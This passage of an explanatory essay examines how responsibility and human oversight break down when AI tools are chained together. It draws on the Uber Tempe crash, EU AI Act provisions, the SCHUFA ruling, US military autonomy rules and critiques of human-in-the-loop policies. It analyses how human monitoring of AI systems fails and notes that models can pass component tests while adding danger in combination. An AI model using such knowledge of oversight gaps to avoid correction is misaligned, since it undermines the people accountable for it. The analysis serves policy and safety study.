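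Regulators and accidents held back self-driving cars for years, but they did not keep a human driver in every car. California suspended the permits of one company, Cruise, after its car dragged a pedestrian in October 2023. Waymo kept going and improved its safety record. Regulators made it earn the right to remove the driver, and it now carries passengers with nobody at the wheel.

Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis. That is a large exception, because armies face little liability for their mistakes and fear that an enemy will move faster.

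Liability can also keep a person in the connecting role mainly to take the blame. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across the road. The software had detected her more than five seconds before the impact but never recognized her as a pedestrian. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator who was supposed to watch the road and take over if needed, wasn't watching it. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and got three years' probation.

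## Do laws and safety tests examine the parts or the whole?

The car that killed Elaine Herzberg was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled the braking whenever its own software was driving, so that the two systems wouldn't interfere with each other. When Volvo later simulated the crash with the braking on, the car avoided the collision in most of the variations.

Uber had also written the driving software and hired the operator, so it was at least clear who had put the parts together. In many chains, this is unclear. A supplier tests a component for the job it advertises, a buyer connects the component to others, and nobody tests the combined system. The supplier can then truthfully say that its product worked, and the buyer can say that every product had passed its tests. Palantir gave this kind of answer after the Minab strike, when it said it was not responsible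 for the underlying data.

A law can make somebody responsible for the result. The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed attempt so far.

### How the EU AI Act treats a chain

The Act puts its strictest requirements on "high-risk" systems, which include AI for certain uses in policing, migration, hiring, credit and public benefits. Most of the duties fall on the provider, who develops a system and sells it or puts it into use. The deployer, who uses the system, has fewer duties.

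A system on the high-risk list can still escape the requirements. *Article 6*, whose text the European Commission publishes online, exempts a system that poses no significant risk because it does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task
- improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- detects patterns in past decisions, without changing those decisions unless a person properly reviews them
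- does preparatory work for a later assessment

The exemption never covers profiling, which means automatically evaluating things like a person's behavior, reliability or movements. Providers decide for themselves whether they qualify and must document their reasons, but authorities can overrule them. According to FEDIL, a Luxembourg industry federation, amendments passed in 2026 reduced what these providers have to register.

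This nearly writes into law the first assurance, that limited tools are safe. Recital 53, part of the Act's official explanation, lists "linking data to other data sources" among the preparatory tasks that should have very little effect on the decision that follows. But Sweeney identified a governor's medical records by linking two files.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would close much of this gap. Under the draft, software that scans visa documents, converts them to text and files them in fixed folders could be exempt from high-risk classification. It would lose the exemption if it also labeled some documents as more useful than others, because that could affect the official's decision. If several AI systems together materially influence a decision about a person, the draft treats them as a single system, and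 a component that would be exempt alone is no longer exempt. The draft applies the same rule to AI agents that work together. It also says that requiring a person to be involved is not enough to make a system low-risk.

ICE's ELITE is outside EU law, but a European agency using the same system would struggle to call it exempt. Extracting an address from a warrant might well count as a narrow procedural task on its own. Under the draft, though, it would also matter that the addresses feed a map, that the software scores each address, and that officers use the map to decide where to make arrests.

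The guidelines should be final at the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. Even then, they won't be binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The draft also works best when somebody has designed the combined system. In Robert Dillon's case, officers went from a phone photo to a face search to a witness lineup, and no company had planned that sequence or written down its purpose. The face search would probably be high-risk under the Act, but the later steps would be ordinary police work. So when people carry results from one tool to the next, a regulator may have no combined system to assess, even though the effect on an innocent man is the same as if someone had designed one.

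### Who becomes responsible for the connection?

*Article 25* often makes whoever connects the tools responsible. Anyone who changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. Suppose a company sells a program that sorts mail, and a welfare office adapts it to decide who qualifies for benefits. The office would become the provider and have to show that the adapted system meets the requirements.

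To do that, the office would need to know how the mail sorter fails. The amended article requires the original supplier to hand over technical documentation, describe known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. But the supplier doesn't have to do any of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to become high-risk. If the supplier puts that statement in the manual, the office could have all the responsibility but little of the information it needs.

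Under the European Commission's draft, a company can't keep a product from counting as high-risk by disclaiming high-risk uses in its terms of service if its advertising encourages them.

Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and its component suppliers to agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get. Free open-source tools are exempt, apart from general-purpose models. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that real supply chains are often far more complex than the roles the Act defines. Even with a good agreement with every supplier, a provider might know nothing about how the components behave together, and it is responsible for finding out.

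The Act leaves some chains out altogether. It puts no duties on people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes, which might include someone wearing a homemade I-XRAY. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, also shows that systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes remain outside it, so a European version of Maven would be exempt.

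### What the overseer must be able to do

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, though awareness may not achieve much by itself. In a European Commission experiment, warning hiring and lending professionals that the AI could lead them to discriminate didn't change how often they followed its recommendations.

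The article sets stricter rules for remote biometric identification, such as searching a database for a face from security footage. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national law can waive this check as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to an arrest. Even with the check, both people could mistake the same lookalike for the person in the footage.

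*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes compliance checks ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure how well oversight works. A checklist can confirm that there is a stop button and a trained person beside it, but it takes an experiment to find out whether that person presses it when they should.

None of these high-risk rules applies yet. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the 2026 amendments postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as policing and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that a system already on the market by the first date must comply only if somebody substantially modifies it later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2,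 2030 regardless. A company that buys a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore use it for years without the rules applying.

### When a score counts as a decision

European data protection law is already in force, and the Court of Justice has considered the whole chain when interpreting it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and seriously affect someone. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender had refused a loan to a person with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it supplied only a number and that the lender made the decision.

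The Court ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the judges' concern that treating the score as a "preparatory act" would leave a gap in legal protection. SCHUFA could say that it had decided nothing, and the bank could say that its decision wasn't automated. The Court avoided this gap by considering how lenders used the score, since a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

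This is a better test than asking whether a person signed the letter. A court could apply the same reasoning to a face search that nearly always leads to an arrest, but only under the EU's separate law on police data.

The judges didn't set a threshold for "strongly." Verfassungsblog (2023), a blog on constitutional law, notes that the judges relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave, so the same score might count as a decision at one bank but not at another. Weak influence can also do harm, as the biased AI's advice did in the Commission's experiment. When Article 22 does apply, one of its main protections is the right to have a person intervene, but this protection depends on how well that person reviews the decision.

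### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The best-known American rule on military autonomy is Defense Department Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." It doesn't require a person to approve each attack, and American officials have said that "appropriate" is a flexible term. For a ship's missile defense system, the judgment might be deciding when to switch it on.

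The directive requires realistic testing of whole weapons, and senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before the military develops or uses them. But it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Maven recommends targets to officers, who then order a strike with a separate weapon. The directive's tests and reviews therefore don't cover decision-support software like Maven, even if that software has more influence on what a missile hits than anything inside the missile.

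Other law covers the whole process. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* explains that the laws of war require attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. American doctrine also calls for current data and a military lawyer's review. But a lawyer who reviewed the Minab target using the same outdated record wouldn't have found the mistake. According to the article, a war crimes conviction is unlikely because prosecutors would have to prove intent. It suggests a charge of dereliction of duty if investigators can trace the failure to update the record to one person. That could be fair if that person neglected a clear duty, but it would do little about a failure the article calls systemic.

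### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

Elish, who coined the term "moral crumple zone", drew partly on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve had stuck open and was letting cooling water escape. A light in the control room suggested that the valve had closed, but it showed only that the controls had signaled it to close. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling water. A presidential commission concluded that their actions had turned a minor incident into a serious accident, though it also criticized their training and the design of the control room.

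Operators like these take the blame for a system they had limited control over. A car's crumple zone protects the driver, but Elish wrote that a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the operator's expense. The person at the end of a chain is especially likely to be blamed this way because they may see only an indirect signal, like the light at Three Mile Island or the "93% match" on Dillon's warrant application.

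Ben Green, then a researcher at the University of Michigan, extended the criticism to the law in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make matters worse by making flawed tools look acceptable. An agency can justify adopting a doubtful algorithm by promising that a person will catch its mistakes, and when that fails, the agency and the vendor can blame the reviewer. DHS did something similar with ELITE when it treated human review as a reason for fewer safeguards.

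Green's alternative would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review the case and approve or reject it.

Defenders of oversight rules usually argue that the rules are a minimum. Without them, an agency could remove people from the process, leaving nobody with the authority to override a wrong result. People can also answer questions about how a system was used, and the public learned how ICE used ELITE in Woodburn because officers had to testify under oath. Removing those officers would have made the system harder to challenge without making the face scans any more accurate.

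That is a good reason to keep a person in the chain, but not to give an agency credit for having one. Much depends on what the rule requires the person to do. Under Detroit's settlement, a detective needs evidence from outside the face search and the lineup before seeking a warrant. Agreeing with the software isn't enough, so it is much harder to comply by just signing off.

### What a test of the model leaves out

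Narayanan and Kapoor similarly argued in a 2024 essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, that testing a language model's answers can't establish whether it is safe. If someone asks for a polite email to a company's staff, the model has no way to determine whether the sender is a manager or a criminal. In a phishing email, the dangerous part is usually the link or the attachment, which may never pass through the model. Many of the defenses, such as email filters, therefore have to be outside the model.

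A model's abilities do matter, so the title overstates the case a little. A model with no information about viruses is less useful to an attacker, whatever tools come with it. The Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) describes careful filtering of training data as the safeguard that is currently hardest to remove from an openly released model. But a model can pass its own tests and still add something dangerous to a chain, as Jones and colleagues found when they paired two models.

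People test components partly because there are fewer components than combinations. A chain with three stages and four possible products at each stage has 12 components but 4³ = 64 combinations. Replacing one product means testing the chain again, and the Pentagon replaced the language model in Maven within months.

AI companies and governments now also test models in combination with tools and people. RAND's tests gave agents biological tools, and the UK AI Security Institute's included novice users. Most such tests measure what an attacker or a beginner could do, and far fewer measure how a trained official performs with an ordinary tool in routine work. For example, NIST tests face recognition algorithms but not the police officers who choose from the algorithms' lists of possible matches.

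Often the supplier couldn't test the whole system anyway. Anthropic couldn't see directly how the Pentagon used Claude, so it had no way to test all of Maven. Bengio and colleagues write that responsibility for AI agents is spread across developers, deployers, cloud companies and open-source projects, and that none of them can ensure safety alone. Their research priorities include adversarial tests of several agents working together and benchmarks that better reflect real-world reliability, so both remain unsolved problems. For now, whoever runs a chain of tools is usually in the best position to test it.

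### What would have changed the outcome?

Reformers have proposed several ways to make connected systems safer. The table gives a judgment of how six of them would have affected three of the cases described earlier.

| Remedy | Dillon's arrest | Woodburn | Minab |
|---|---|---|---|
| System-level evaluation | Could have shown that the lineup added little | Could have measured how often street scans gave a wrong name | Could have shown that nobody was checking for old records |
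| Audit of reachable capabilities | Little | Could have revealed the search by neighborhood in advance | Nothing, since the problem was a missing link |
| Limits on linking databases | Little | Fewer addresses on the map | Might have made things worse |
| Logs of each hand-off | Could have shown the judge how weak the match was | Evidence for the court, after the arrest | Evidence for investigators, after the strike |
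| Minimum review time | Nothing, since police had months | Little | Little, without newer images |
| Independent information and power to stop | Probably no warrant | Probably no arrest | Probably no strike on the school |

System-level evaluation has the best evidence behind it. A test of the software alone, for example, would have missed how often Australian passport staff chose wrongly from its lists. An agency that plants known errors in its chain, to estimate what share people catch, needs roughly this many:

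n = 1.96² × c(1 − c) / d²

Here c is the share of planted errors that people catch, and d is the margin of error at 95% confidence. If people catch about 60% and the agency wants to measure that rate to within ten percentage points, it needs to plant about 92 errors. A small police department might not run that many searches in a year. On Florida's shared system, 92 would be a little over 1% of one month's searches.

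An audit of reachable capabilities would use the closure from Spera's theorem to list everything a set of tools could do together. Such an audit could have revealed what I-XRAY would do, but none of the companies whose products the students combined had any reason to run one. These audits suit an agency that controls all its tools and can keep the list of rules up to date.

Limits on linking records can protect people even when every officer is careless. If the Internal Revenue Service had not shared taxpayers' addresses with ICE, nobody at ICE could have misused them. But a general ban would also block useful links, such as the plate search in Dillon's case or a link to the analyst's note about the Minab school. A more careful rule might let agencies freely use a record to clear a person or building, but require permission to use it to add one to a list.

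Logs can omit relevant evidence. Article 12 of the AI Act requires a remote biometric system to record when someone used it, which database it searched, the input that led to a match and who verified the result. In a case like Dillon's, the log would include the poor photograph, but not necessarily the other possible matches or a search of plate readers that found nothing. Logs also can't prevent harm unless someone sees them in time. Prosecutors receive Detroit's forms on picture quality when they charge someone, which may be after the arrest.

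A minimum review time works mainly as a limit on volume. With R reviewers working h hours a day and a minimum of t minutes per case:

maximum cases per day = 60Rh / t

Twenty reviewers working ten hours could approve 36,000 names in a day at 20 seconds each, or nearly everyone on the reported Lavender list. At ten minutes each, they could approve 1,200 a day, and the list would take a month. The army would have had to hire many more reviewers or choose fewer targets. The extra time would help only if reviewers had additional information to examine.

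The last remedy would probably have helped in all three cases, because the missing information was available. Police had Dillon's plate search, M-J-M-A- had a valid visa, and the school was visible on Google Earth. Checking that kind of information doesn't take much time either. Checking recent images for half an hour per target would have taken 500 hours for the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran, and the two countries had already spent thousands of hours on their lists.

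Giving reviewers the power to stop the process is harder, because they often work for the people who want the result. The commanders who reportedly bypassed the software's warnings before Minab could have overruled a junior analyst just as easily. Detroit's detectives also work for the department that wants the arrest, but a federal court can enforce the rules there until 2028.
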